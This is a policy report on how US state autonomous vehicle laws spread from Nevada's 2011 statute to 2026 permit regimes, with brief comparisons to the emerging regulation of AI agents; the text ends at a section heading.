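# How autonomous vehicle laws spread from state to state, and what that predicts for the regulation of AI agents

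## Who regulates cars, drivers and software in the United States

An autonomous vehicle (AV) is a vehicle whose automated driving system does all the driving, at least within set conditions, with no human needed to take over. American states have passed AV laws since 2011, but Congress has never enacted AV safety standards. AV law has therefore developed state by state, with some legislatures copying their neighbours and others competing to attract AV companies. States have now begun to make rules that apply to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, again before any national statute has settled the matter. Whether these rules will spread as AV laws did depends in part on which powers belong to the federal government and which to the states.

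### The car is federal, the driver belongs to the state

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the US Department of Transportation, regulates vehicles. It writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover parts such as brake hoses, mirrors, seat belts, airbags and steering columns. Manufacturers certify that their own products meet the standards, and cars do not need NHTSA's approval before they go on sale. The agency checks afterwards by testing vehicles and investigating defects, and it can order a recall. An investigation generally takes 4 to 18 months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026).

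States regulate the human driver and most of what happens on the road. NHTSA's 2017 guidance, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, lists their duties as licensing drivers, registering vehicles, making and enforcing traffic law, inspecting vehicles if they choose to, and regulating insurance and liability. For a new car in Ohio, federal standards govern the brakes, while the state issues the driver's licence and the plates, sets the speed limit and decides how much insurance the owner must carry.

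Under the U.S. Code's *Relationship to other laws*, section 30103 of title 49, once a federal safety standard is in effect for some aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state may keep its own standard for that aspect only if the two are identical. Where NHTSA has set no standard, this clause does not stop a state from acting. The section also preserves common-law liability, so a manufacturer that has met every federal standard can still be sued for damages.

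Lawyers call the displacement of a lower government's law by a higher one's preemption. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, sort it into kinds:

- Express preemption occurs when a federal statute or regulation contains explicit words that displace state law, as section 30103 does.
- Field preemption occurs when federal regulation of a subject is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that courts infer there is no room left for the states; nuclear safety is an example.
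- Conflict preemption occurs when nobody could obey the federal and the state law at once, or when the state law is an obstacle to what Congress set out to achieve.

A statute with an express preemption clause can still preempt state law in the other ways. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that federal car safety regulation barred certain state damages claims, even though the express clause did not cover them. The statute therefore protects common-law suits less than its wording suggests.

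### When the driver is a piece of equipment

SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into six levels, and NHTSA uses the same scale.

| SAE level | What the system does | What the human must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or steps in for a moment | Drive | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drive | Adaptive cruise control |
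| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Supervise constantly | Lane centering combined with adaptive cruise control |
| 3 | Drives within set conditions | Take over when the system reaches its limits | A system that drives in traffic jams |
| 4 | Drives within set conditions | Nothing | Robotaxis in Phoenix and Austin |
| 5 | Drives everywhere | Nothing | None in use |

Levels 0 to 2 are driver assistance, meaning that a human is still driving, however much the car does. Level 3 is in between, because the human may stop driving but has to be ready to start again. Only Levels 4 and 5 are AVs. The levels are easy to confuse, since a Level 2 car on the highway and a Level 4 robotaxi can look much the same from the next lane. Official terms add to the confusion, because the Department of Transportation prefers "automated" to "autonomous", and the Congressional Research Service applies "automated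 vehicle" to the whole scale.

Up to Level 3 the old division still works, because a licensed person is behind the wheel. It starts to fail at Level 4, where a car may have no human driver. In November 2015 Google asked NHTSA how the safety standards applied to a car it was designing with no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal. Many of the standards refer to "the driver", which federal regulations defined as the occupant seated immediately behind the steering control. Google's car had no such occupant. NHTSA (2016) agreed to treat the self-driving system as the driver, and described it as "an item of motor vehicle equipment".

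An automated driving system doesn't fit this division because it is both equipment, which NHTSA regulates, and the driver, which the states regulate. A state examiner who wants to know whether the driver is competent has no person to road-test. The examiner would have to assess software, but vehicle design and performance are federal responsibilities.

NHTSA's own rules and tests also fit driverless cars poorly. The brake standard required that a foot control activate the brakes, and NHTSA pointed out that a computer has no feet. Calling the computer the driver did not change the rule's plain words, so Google would need either an amended standard or an exemption. Another standard required certain warning lights to be visible to the driver. NHTSA accepted that this could mean visible to the computer, but it could not verify compliance because it had no test for what a computer sees. Ten years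 later, in June 2026, NHTSA proposed changing the brake standard for vehicles without manual controls, and it was still taking comments in July.

Exemptions have also been slow. A manufacturer can ask for an exemption to build up to 2,500 non-compliant vehicles a year, but NHTSA did not grant one for commercial robotaxis without a steering wheel or pedals until 2026 (Fischer 2026, *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*).

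Most companies avoided this difficulty by keeping the steering wheel and pedals. A robotaxi with ordinary controls can meet existing federal standards, its manufacturer certifies that it does, and no federal official has to approve it before it operates with an empty front seat. No federal standard yet sets how well the system must drive. States can allow or block the vehicle beforehand through their control of licensing, registration and traffic law. They could even prohibit it unintentionally. NHTSA mentioned that some states required drivers to keep one hand on the steering wheel at all times, a rule that wasn't written with computers in mind. This division of authority probably explains better than any deliberate decision in Washington why AV law became state law.

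The formal division between federal and state authority has not changed. The Department of Transportation published a national AV strategy in September 2026, and Fischer reports that it leaves licensing, registration and traffic enforcement with the states. However, the strategy also recognizes that an AV's traffic violation may be evidence of a safety defect. When a human runs a red light, the violation concerns only that driver, but when an AV does, every car with the same software may be prone to do it, so a single event can lead to both a state penalty and a federal recall. According to an older Congressional Research Service report, *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Deployment*, Congress had not legislated partly because of disputes over how far to alter the traditional division "as the roles of driver and vehicle merge".

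The boundary between federal and state authority may still shift without action by Congress. The Unified Agenda, the federal government's public list of planned rules, includes one on assessing the performance of automated driving systems. NHTSA expects to identify the driving skills these systems need and develop objective, repeatable tests for them. That would come close to a federal driving test, and states have always been responsible for driving tests. If the agency ever made its tests a binding standard, section 30103 would preempt any state rule on the same aspect of performance that was not identical. The plan is still at its earliest stage, a request for public comment. NHTSA's nonbinding 2017 guidance had already urged states to leave the safety design and performance of these systems to the federal government.

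### Software has no such division

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as using software, sending messages or spending money, with limited human oversight. A chatbot that suggests what to stock in a vending machine is not an agent in this sense unless it also orders the stock.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) opens with an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a small vending machine in its office. Claude was to find products that employees wanted, set prices, manage the inventory and make a profit. It found suppliers for specialty drinks, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and finished the month at a loss. Anthropic later repeated the trial with better models and a second agent as supervisor, and results in its own offices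 improved substantially. The same setup in the offices of the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

AI agents and AVs have a good deal in common, and they pose a similar legal difficulty. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes agents by four properties: how independently they act, how much they affect their surroundings, how complex their goals are, and how many kinds of task they can do. It adapts the SAE levels for the first property and profiles a Waymo robotaxi as one example. By its account an AV is itself an AI agent, but this report compares AVs with agents that act through software. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that such agents do not fit existing rules, which tend to assume a fixed product whose effects pass through a human user, much as Google's car did not fit a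 rule about a driver's foot.

Cars had a long-standing and fairly clear division of regulatory labour before autonomous vehicles upset it, but software has no comparable arrangement. No federal agency licenses software, or AI agents in particular, and no agency has the power to set safety standards for agents in general and recall those that fail. No state registers agents as it registers cars, or tests them before companies deploy them. The company that runs the vending machine may need the same business permits as any other shopkeeper, but those permits apply to the company and its trade, and don't involve checking whether the agent can do the job well.

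General laws, including contract, tort, agency and employment law, still apply to what AI agents do, as Gardhouse and colleagues observe, and much of that is state law. The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and requires some of them to pass an assessment before sale, an approach modeled on European product safety law. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but they do not automatically fall into the high-risk class, which carries most of the duties.

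In *The Future of AI Is in the States*, Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues (2023) found federal principles for the government's own use of AI and recommendations from individual departments, but no uniform national regime. They expected the states to fill the gap and used AV law as their main example of how. An AI law can therefore start in any state, and whether it spreads depends on how other governments judge it.

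### How a law gets from one state to the next

Political scientists call this policy diffusion, the process by which one government's choice changes the chance that others make the same choice. The survey article *Transnational diffusion* describes it as a consequence of interdependence between governments. If a dozen states pass AV laws in the same year only because the cars became ready that year, that is not diffusion, even if the laws look alike, because no state influenced another. Gilardi (2016) makes the related point that diffusion is a process, not an outcome. Similar laws are therefore a reason to look for diffusion, but they do not prove it.

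There are four usual explanations of how the influence works.

Learning means adopting a policy because of evidence about how it worked elsewhere. For example, a school district might start its high schools later after reading that attendance rose when a neighboring district did so.

Emulation means copying a policy because of who adopted it, without evidence of its results. For example, a small town might ban plastic bags because San Francisco did, without checking whether the ban made San Francisco cleaner.

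Competition means adopting a policy to win business from other states or to avoid losing it to them. For example, a state drops its sales tax on clothing for a weekend in August because its shoppers would otherwise drive across the border. According to Mallinson and colleagues, state legislators often make this defensive argument, pointing to what a neighboring state offers. Companies can exploit the competition by locating where the rules suit them and then pressing other places to match those rules.

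Coercion is pressure from a higher government, by mandate, money or preemption (overriding a lower government's laws). A credible threat of preemption also counts. In 1984 Congress decided to withhold part of the federal highway money of any state that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and within four years every state had 21 as its minimum age.

All four mechanisms can affect the same policy. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, studied three types of antismoking rule in the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000. They found evidence that cities learned from earlier adopters, competed with nearby cities, imitated larger cities (emulation, which they call "imitation") and responded to coercion by state governments.

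The mechanisms are hard to tell apart. A legislator who copies Nevada's AV statute may have studied its results, admired Nevada, or worried about losing a test track to it, and the bill will read the same in each case. But the difference matters a good deal for safety. Where states learn from results, fewer should follow a rule as evidence comes in that it works badly. Where they emulate another state, that evidence doesn't lead them to correct the rule, and they can copy its drafting mistakes too. Where they compete, they favour whatever the companies want, which is often lighter regulation but may also be a clear rule that lets the companies operate at all.

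Which of these forces caused AV laws to spread from state to state, and are the same forces now shaping the rules for AI agents?

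## How autonomous vehicle rules spread across the states, 2011 to 2026

Nevada passed the first AV law in 2011. California followed in 2012 with SB 1298, which let companies test AVs on public roads with a driver on board. By mid-2026, somewhat more than half of the states allowed AVs to operate with no driver. Published totals differ, mostly because sources count different things.

### How many states have AV laws

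Mallinson and colleagues made the broadest count, sorting the AV laws that states passed from 2010 to 2023 into six kinds of provision. Their table shows at least one kind in 40 states, but some of these laws have little to do with driverless cars. Indiana's only entry, for instance, seems to be based on changes to its taxes on truck operators and fuel.

*State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a report for the transport department of Washington, D.C., includes a narrower table from about June 2023. The table lists 23 states that allowed deployment, meaning operation for the public or for business. Three of them allowed it only for commercial vehicles. Another ten states allowed only testing.

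The counts of deployment states from 2026 are closer together. MultiState's *States Ramp Up Autonomous Vehicle Laws as Deployment Expands* (2026) reports that 26 states allowed full deployment in April. *Highly automated vehicles* (2026), a July table from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, shows 28. Smith's *State Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Insurance* (2026), a paper for the Connecticut legislature, identifies 26 in July. The two July counts differ because IIHS includes Michigan and Virginia and Smith does not. Michigan allows deployment only in on-demand ride networks, and Smith classes it as a testing state. Virginia has only a pilot programme for trucks that carry crash cushions to protect road crews.

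| Date | States | What the count covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2023 | 40 | Any of six kinds of AV provision | Mallinson and colleagues |
| About June 2023 | 23 | Deployment, including three states with commercial vehicles only | Buckley and colleagues |
| April 2026 | 26 | Full deployment | MultiState |
| July 2026 | 28 | Deployment, however narrow | IIHS |
| July 2026 | 38 | A rule on AV liability insurance, for testing or operation | Smith |

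Kentucky, Montana, New Mexico and South Dakota joined the deployment states between the 2023 and 2026 tables, as did Virginia, which has a pilot. In July 2026 another eight states allowed only testing, and IIHS listed no AV rules for the remaining 14. That last figure depends on what counts as a rule, since Smith finds testing arrangements in five of the 14, including a voluntary notification form in Oregon.

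The Northeast has been the region most reluctant to allow deployment. Only two of its nine states, New Hampshire and Pennsylvania, allow it, which fits the caution that Mallinson and colleagues saw there in 2023. The other regional patterns they described match current laws less well. For example, they grouped Washington with California as western states that encouraged AVs, but Washington still allows only testing. More states may soon allow operation. Legislators in Alaska and Missouri considered bills to do so in 2026, and New Jersey's legislature had one before it in July.

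Far fewer states have many AVs on their roads. Since 2021, companies have reported 1,352 AV crashes in California, 435 in Arizona, 237 in Texas, and fewer than 100 in any other state. The California State Assembly's background paper *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) infers from these counts that AVs operate mainly in those three states. Crash counts are a rough measure of where AVs drive, but the gap is large, so most states that allow deployment have probably had few AVs to supervise so far.

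### From testing to trucks

The early laws covered testing, usually of a small number of vehicles. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued its first regulations in 2014, for tests with a driver. Connecticut was more cautious. According to a paper by the law firm Dentons (2019), it required approval in several stages and confined tests to four municipalities. Some states were still setting testing rules long after others had moved on. The governors of Illinois and Ohio did so by executive order in 2018, and Minnesota's governor did the same in 2019.

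A second group of laws, starting around 2017, allowed driverless deployment. California began allowing driverless testing and deployment by permit in April 2018. Florida's HB 311, passed in 2019, let any driverless vehicle operate if it was insured and could comply with existing state and federal law. West Virginia's Fully Autonomous Vehicle Act, passed in 2022, covered private cars, ride networks and trucks.

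Several states seem to have gone straight to this stage. Mallinson and colleagues found that 18 states had passed laws authorizing tests by 2023, fewer than the 23 listed as allowing deployment in the table from the same year. The two sources may classify some statutes differently, so the exact gap means little. But a state that lets any qualifying AV drive on its roads doesn't need a separate testing law, and many legislatures apparently saw no reason to require testing before deployment.

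States were also passing laws for trucks. The first ones covered platoons, groups of trucks that follow each other closely using electronic coordination. Ordinary traffic law forbids such short gaps, so states had to make exceptions. Around the time California began taking applications for driverless tests, Electronic Design reported that 11 states had made such exceptions and that platooning was the most popular subject of AV legislation. Later statutes allowed trucks to operate without a driver. In 2023 Alabama, Arkansas and Louisiana allowed deployment only for commercial vehicles. Alabama has since extended its rules to private cars, while Louisiana's still cover only commercial vehicles.

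California was late to allow heavy AVs. It barred AVs above 10,000 pounds until April 2026, and it still bars those that carry hazardous materials, oversized loads or bulk liquids. Heavy AVs also can't use local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, unless the road is on a direct route to a place such as a depot or fuel station.

The same California regulations are part of a fourth phase, beginning around 2024, when some states that already had AVs on their roads tightened their rules. How much each state tightened its rules depends on what they were before.

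### Three ways to let a car drive itself

California requires a company to get a DMV permit to test with a safety driver, then another to test without a driver, and then a third to deploy. By June 2026, 36 companies held the first permit, six had received the second, and three had received a permit to deploy without a driver. One of those three was Cruise, whose permit the state had since taken away.

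The steps became stricter in 2026. The earlier regulations set no minimum mileage for a company to move up. The new minimum in each phase is 50,000 test miles for a light vehicle and 500,000 for a heavy one, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The company must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle, its software and the way the company runs it are safe.

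Once the DMV allows its vehicles to drive, a robotaxi company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry passengers. According to CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed decision from September, the company must first get a permit as a charter carrier, as a limousine firm would, and then a place in one of four AV programmes: a pilot or full deployment, each with or without a driver. For driverless deployment, staff review the application and the commissioners vote on it. The DMV's new regulations left these CPUC requirements in place, as the law firm Covington noted in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

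The second approval takes time. CPUC issued its first driverless deployment permit in June 2022, four years after the DMV began allowing driverless deployment (CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*). CPUC (2026) approved a Waymo filing on August 14, six and a half months after Waymo first submitted it. Some of the work has also been rather pointless. The charter rules require a 19-point inspection that includes windshield wipers and rear-view mirrors, so Zoox, whose robotaxi has neither, had to ask for an exemption. The September proposal would make such requests unnecessary.

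Arizona relies on self-certification, and no official tests a vehicle before it operates without a driver. The company gives the state a written statement that its vehicles meet the legal conditions, along with a plan for how police should deal with them.

Under a third design, a statute allows any AV that meets a list of conditions, and the company does not have to apply. Florida uses this design, as Texas did before 2025. The table compares the rules for an ordinary passenger AV that a company runs without a driver.

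| | California since April 2026 | Arizona | Texas before 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before driverless operation | Three DMV permits in turn, plus CPUC approval to carry passengers | Company's written statement | No application |
| Test miles | 50,000 in each phase | None | None |
| Minimal risk condition | Company explains how the vehicle reaches it | Company certifies that the vehicle can reach it | Not in the conditions |
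| Plan for police and other responders | Yes, with yearly updates | Yes | No |
| Liability insurance | At least $5 million | Same as for other cars | Same as for other cars |
| Routine reports on driving | Yes | No | No, but a recording device on board |

The minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped condition that the vehicle can reach by itself when something fails, for example by pulling onto the shoulder. This ability replaces the fallback driver that a Level 3 car relies on. Arizona accepts an assurance that the vehicle can reach this condition, while California requires an explanation of how it does so.

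California's plans for emergency responders have grown more detailed as well. Companies must answer responders' calls within 30 seconds. When local officials declare an emergency zone, companies have two minutes to direct their vehicles out of it. Police who see an AV commit a moving violation can issue a notice of noncompliance, which the company must pass to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 hours if the officer saw a danger of injury.

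The differences are greatest in data reporting. California used to require companies testing autonomous vehicles to report crashes to the DMV and to file yearly reports of disengagements, occasions when the test driver or the system switched off the automated driving. A company could stop sending both once it had a permit to deploy its cars to the public, although it still had to report crashes to the federal government. The 2026 regulations drop disengagement reports. They require all companies, whether they are testing or deploying vehicles, to report crashes, miles driven, system failures and immobilizations, which are stops in a traffic lane that end only when a person retrieves or drives the vehicle. Companies that are still testing must also report hard braking, defined as slowing by at least 3 metres per second at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared.

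Some states fall between these designs. Kansas requires a licensed driver in the vehicle for the first 12 months, and Arkansas for the first six. Kansas exempts vehicles that lack manual controls.

### Texas adds an authorization

The older Texas statute required an AV to be capable of obeying traffic law, carry a recording device, comply with federal law, have a Texas title and registration, and have insurance. Most of these requirements already applied to every other car. The statute also barred state agencies from imposing any "franchise or other regulation" on AV operation. An owner could tell the Texas DMV that a vehicle was automated but did not have to, so the state had no complete list of the AVs on its roads.

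SB 2807, which the legislature passed in 2025, changed this. The sponsor's statement of purpose, in the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), discusses whether a trucking firm that installs safety equipment risks turning its contractors into employees. It does not mention AVs, although they take up most of the final text, so legislators may well have added the AV provisions late.

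The law keeps the list of conditions and adds the minimal risk condition to it. It also requires anyone who carries passengers or goods commercially without a human driver to get authorization from the Texas DMV. To get it, a company must acknowledge that its vehicles meet the six conditions and certify that it has given the state police a plan for emergency responders. Operating without authorization is a misdemeanor, and each day counts as a separate offence.

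The authorization is much less demanding than a California permit. The department must approve any complete application. It cannot require test miles or a safety case, or refuse because it doubts the company's statements. The authorization is free and never expires, according to the Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. In effect, Texas moved from the third design to something close to Arizona's.

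The new powers matter more after approval, though the procedure is slow. If the department finds that an AV is unsafe and endangers the public, it notifies the company and gives it a reasonable period to fix the problem. The department suspends or restricts the authorization only if the company fails to certify a fix. The company then has 10 days to ask for a review, and the suspension takes effect when the decision becomes final. The company can then demand a hearing, and if the hearing does not take place in time, the authorization is automatically restored. The department can act faster on paperwork than on safety, because it can immediately suspend a company that fails to update its documents.

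The threshold is also high. An AV counts as endangering the public only if it has caused or is likely to cause serious bodily injury, and the department does not expect to act on less serious cases. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) connects the new rules with robotaxis that blocked first responders. Some such incidents may fall below the threshold, although police can still issue a traffic citation to the vehicle's owner or the authorization holder.

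The requirement became enforceable on May 28, 2026, and the department opened a public complaint process within days (Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026)). There is little sign that the requirement has kept companies away. The Texas DPS's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) already listed responder plans from 16 companies on February 27. In September, Tesla began running Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, in Austin (Associated Press' *Tesla launches steering-wheel-free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026)).

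Nevada uses another control, a cap on fleet size. In August its transportation authority let three companies carry paying passengers around Las Vegas in driverless cars. For the first 12 months, Tesla may run up to 5,000 vehicles, and Waymo and Aviari up to 1,000 each, according to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026).

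### Permission spread further than oversight

Mallinson and colleagues looked for six subjects in each state's laws: commercial use, insurance and liability, licensing and registration, operator requirements, testing, and the privacy of vehicle data. Only California covered all six. Florida, Michigan and Nevada covered five, while 12 states covered one and 10 covered none. The median state covered two.

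Privacy rules were the least common type. Only five states had them: California, Georgia, Michigan, Nevada and Pennsylvania. California requires manufacturers to get passengers' written consent before collecting or sharing their personal information. The laws in Michigan and Nevada don't specifically mention AVs. Mallinson and colleagues suggest that privacy rules take time and expertise that other states may not want to commit, or that they meet needs specific to one state.

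Another explanation is that states address privacy outside their AV statutes. The June 2023 table in Buckley and colleagues also has a privacy column, which marks nine states. Only California is on both lists. The table's list apparently includes general privacy laws, since a note says that Washington's law covers only health data. A robotaxi passenger in Colorado may therefore have some privacy protection that an inventory of AV statutes misses.

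The table by Mallinson and colleagues has other limits. It shows Nebraska with no provisions, while the other table from 2023 lists it as a deployment state. It also records only whether a state has a rule on a subject, not how demanding the rule is. Smith finds that 38 states have rules on liability insurance for AVs, for example, but 19 of them require only what they require of any car. California requires $5 million, while the basic minimum in Texas is $30,000 for one injured person, $60,000 for everyone injured in a crash and $25,000 for property. Robotaxis in Texas, though, must now meet the higher requirements for ride-hailing under SB 2807.

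More than half of the states that allow driverless operation require only ordinary vehicle insurance. Higher minimums mostly apply to testing. New Hampshire, for example, requires $5 million of coverage to test an autonomous vehicle but only the ordinary minimum to deploy one. This suggests that insurance requirements don't follow risk, because a state that based them on risk would be unlikely to require less once the vehicles were carrying the public.

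Even fewer states require prior approval. Smith's insurance table includes 25 states that allow operation, and it lists only Arkansas and California as requiring approval first. That is an undercount, because it omits the new authorization in Texas and Nevada's permits for ride networks. Even so, most states that let AVs drive themselves did not adopt California's test miles, reports or sequence of permits.

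The record therefore supports the view that states adopted laws permitting AVs more readily than laws overseeing them. This is partly because a state has to allow driverless cars before it has any to supervise, and Texas added its authorization requirement only when it had a good many. The counts also can't establish that one state copied another, and they give Nebraska the same weight as California. Two of the three states where AVs mostly drive, California and Texas, now require some form of approval before a company can operate commercially without a driver, though Texas cannot refuse a complete application.

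## Where the text of autonomous vehicle laws came from

The wording of autonomous vehicle laws, unlike their number, can show whether one state copied another. Two legislatures might independently decide to allow driverless cars, but they would be unlikely to write the same list of parking and braking aids in the same order. The wording of the early laws traces back to Nevada, where Google had asked for a law.

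### What Google asked for

In January 2011 David Goldwater, a Nevada legislator turned lobbyist, talked with one of the leaders of Google's self-driving car project at a trade show in Las Vegas. According to Pritchard's *How Google got states to legalize driverless cars* (2014), Goldwater advised the company to start in Nevada, whose legislature tends to regulate lightly, before trying California. Google hired him. The *New York Times*, as quoted in a post from UMBC, a Maryland university, reported that he was promoting two measures. One provided for licensing and testing AVs, and the other was an exemption to permit texting.

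The first measure became half of bill AB 511, and the other half was a parking scheme for electric cars, which a General Motors lobbyist presented at the same hearing. Goldwater wanted the state's DMV to write rules for AVs and create a driver's licence endorsement for them. He asked for no money or tax breaks, and argued that "getting the law ahead of technology" would attract business. When a member asked whether the technology would be developed in Nevada, Goldwater answered that it was "hard to commit to be somewhere". Nobody spoke against the bill, according to the Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Assembly Committee on Transportation* (2011).

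The law defined an autonomous vehicle as one that used "artificial intelligence, sensors and global positioning system coordinates" to drive itself, with no human actively intervening (Nevada Legislature's *Nevada Autonomous Vehicle Legislation*). This closely matched Google's own car, which Goldwater had told the committee used satellite positioning, radar, lasers, cameras and detailed maps. Read literally, the definition excluded any car that could find its way without satellites. A comment from Stanford CIS (2011), an internet law centre, called the definition "unclear, even circular" because many cars on sale already did some of the driving, and the legislature surely didn't mean to make the state test and certify a self-parking Lexus.

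AB 511 left the DMV to write most of the rules, including those on safety standards, insurance and where companies could test. The DMV's staff had a few months to do this for a technology they did not know. Pritchard reports that a Google lawyer, David Estrada, travelled from San Francisco to the drafting meetings. Bruce Breslow, who led the DMV, credited Estrada with suggestions that made the rules far shorter and less onerous. Bryant Walker Smith, a law scholar then at Stanford, attended a session where Google, not the DMV, responded to the car industry's suggestions.

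The resulting draft, from October 2011, solved the problem of the Lexus by excluding driver aids, among them "park assist, adaptive cruise control, lane keep assist, lane departure warning", unless they could drive the car without human control or monitoring (Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles' *Proposed Regulation of the Department of Motor Vehicles* (2011)).

### The same words in Florida and California

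Three months later, a Florida legislator filed a bill that listed the same seven driver aids in the same order. The only difference in the list is a misspelling, "emergency breaking" (Florida House of Representatives' *HB 1207* (2012)).

Nevada then revised its list in the Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles' *Adopted Regulation of the Department of Motor Vehicles* (2012), changing "park assist" to "parking assistance" and the odd phrase "queuing assistant" to "queuing assistance". The version that Florida passed in March 2012, Florida House of Representatives' *CS/HB 1207* (2012), also has "parking assistance" but keeps "queuing assistant". Florida's drafters apparently updated their text to match Nevada's revision but missed the second change.

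California followed in August with *SB 1298* (2012). Its list uses the short forms of Nevada's draft, but its clause on recording crash data repeats Nevada's final rule almost exactly.

| | Nevada's final rule | Florida's law | California's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the car can drive without | "the active control or continuous monitoring of a natural person" | "the active control or monitoring by a human operator" | "the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator" |
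| Last driver aid named in the list | "traffic jam and queuing assistance" | "traffic jam and queuing assistant" | "traffic jam and queuing assist" |
| The operator | Whoever "causes the autonomous vehicle to engage" | Whoever "causes the vehicle's autonomous technology to engage" | The person in the driver's seat or, if it is empty, whoever "causes the autonomous technology to engage" |
| Crash recorder | "in addition to, and separate from, any other mechanism required by law" | None | Same words as Nevada |

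The Florida and California laws also share passages with each other. Both declare that the state does not "prohibit or specifically regulate" the operation of AVs, which was helpful to Google because it had been testing in California without any AV law. Both also provide that NHTSA's regulations override the new law in a conflict. Florida's clause refers to a conflict "with this section", while California's refers to one "with any other state law or regulation", which makes little sense and looks like a slip in adapting the text.

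The states copied definitions much more closely than duties. Nevada required two people in every test car, 10,000 miles of earlier autonomous driving, and a bond of $1 million to $3 million depending on the size of the fleet. Florida dropped the mileage requirement, asked for only one person, and required $5 million of insurance. It also let anyone with a driver's licence operate an AV. California copied the $5 million figure, but it banned AVs outside testing until its DMV had approved the manufacturer's application. Nevada adopted the $5 million requirement in 2013 (Hubbard, 2017, *Synthesis of Automated Vehicle Legislation*).

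Local lobbying explains one of the differences. Carmakers worried that they would be liable when somebody else's self-driving equipment failed in one of their cars. Florida gave them a defence against such suits. In California, trial lawyers successfully opposed such a defence, and the Assembly's floor analysis of SB 1298 (2012) records that the two sides could not agree on wording.

The list of exclusions also appears in Michigan's 2013 law, Michigan Legislature's *Act No. 231* (2013), with the same items in the same order. A 2016 bill replaced the older term "automated technology" with "automated driving system" but kept the list. Michigan Legislature's *SB0706*, a bill from the 2021–2022 session, also kept it, when the wording was ten years old.

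None of these texts shows who brought the wording from one state to another. Google is an obvious candidate, since it helped shape Nevada's rules and promoted California's bill, but legislative staff could also have copied the Nevada draft on their own.

### Little to learn from

Learning, in the sense used here, requires results, and Florida had none to look at. Its governor signed the law on April 13, 2012, before Nevada's officials gave an AV its first road test on May 1. The Florida House of Representatives' *Final Bill Analysis* (2012) cites three sources on AVs: a TED talk and a newspaper article, both about Google's car, and Nevada's AB 511.

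California's legislators voted in late August, so they could have considered that one test, but they would have learned little from it. Harris obtained the driving log through public records requests for *How Google's Autonomous Car Passed the First U.S. State Self-Driving Test*. Google had chosen the 22-kilometre route and set limits on the roads and weather, and its engineers still had to take control twice. The test included no roundabouts because Google had said they were particularly difficult. Breslow told colleagues they couldn't fail an applicant for something it said its vehicle couldn't yet do. The California floor analysis mentions that Nevada had licensed Google but not how the test went.

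California did have experience with the cars themselves. Google had driven them there for more than 100,000 miles by early 2011, and the bill declares that AVs had "been operated safely" in the state. This was evidence about the technology with a human ready to take over, not about whether Nevada's rules worked. According to the floor analysis, some observers thought it premature to provide for driverless operation before there was extensive road experience.

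Nevada did not produce much evidence afterwards either. Google did most of its testing in California. Its Nevada licence expired in May 2013, and Google did not renew it for at least eight months.

The copying of 2012 was therefore closer to emulation than to learning, although Nevada's prestige probably mattered little, because Nevada had the only text available. Alex Padilla, the state senator behind California's bill, said that Nevada's law helped him persuade colleagues to act. Pritchard connects this with the fear of losing a flagship company's jobs, which is a form of competition. Distinguishing these motives requires statistical studies of adoption, because it can't be done from the wording of the laws.

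Some states waited. According to Hubbard, the AV legislation of Alabama, North Dakota, Utah and Vermont did nothing at that stage except order studies.

### The official templates

NHTSA offered states a template in 2016, five years after AB 511. Its voluntary Model State Policy set out which matters were the states' responsibility and suggested procedures for approving tests, registering vehicles and handling insurance, so that an AV could cross state lines without trouble.

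The federal policy seems to have mainly affected the vocabulary of state laws. Hubbard credits it with making state definitions more consistent, as many states began to refer to the SAE levels. But states still differed on which levels they covered. Nevada's 2017 law counts Levels 3 to 5 as autonomous, while Colorado's, from the same year, covers only Levels 4 and 5. In September 2017 NHTSA replaced the policy with *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, which gave states a list of best practices instead of a model policy.

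State officials and lawyers wrote their own templates. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents the heads of state DMVs, publishes guidelines. According to Buckley and colleagues, the 2024 edition recommends clearer definitions, formal committees and a structured permit process. The Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers the states appoint to draft laws for all of them, completed its Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act in 2019. Under the act, a company known as an "automated driving provider" declares itself responsible for how a vehicle drives. The 2012 laws had instead treated whoever switched the system on as the operator, and that person could be a passenger.

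The uniform act has not been widely adopted, unlike the commission's act on electronic transactions, which nearly every state adopted. Timing may be part of the reason, since twenty states had AV laws by late 2017 and would have had to rewrite them to adopt the uniform act. In 2024 Loftus-Otway and Gallun, whose work Buckley and colleagues review, were still urging states to adopt it.

### A carmaker's template

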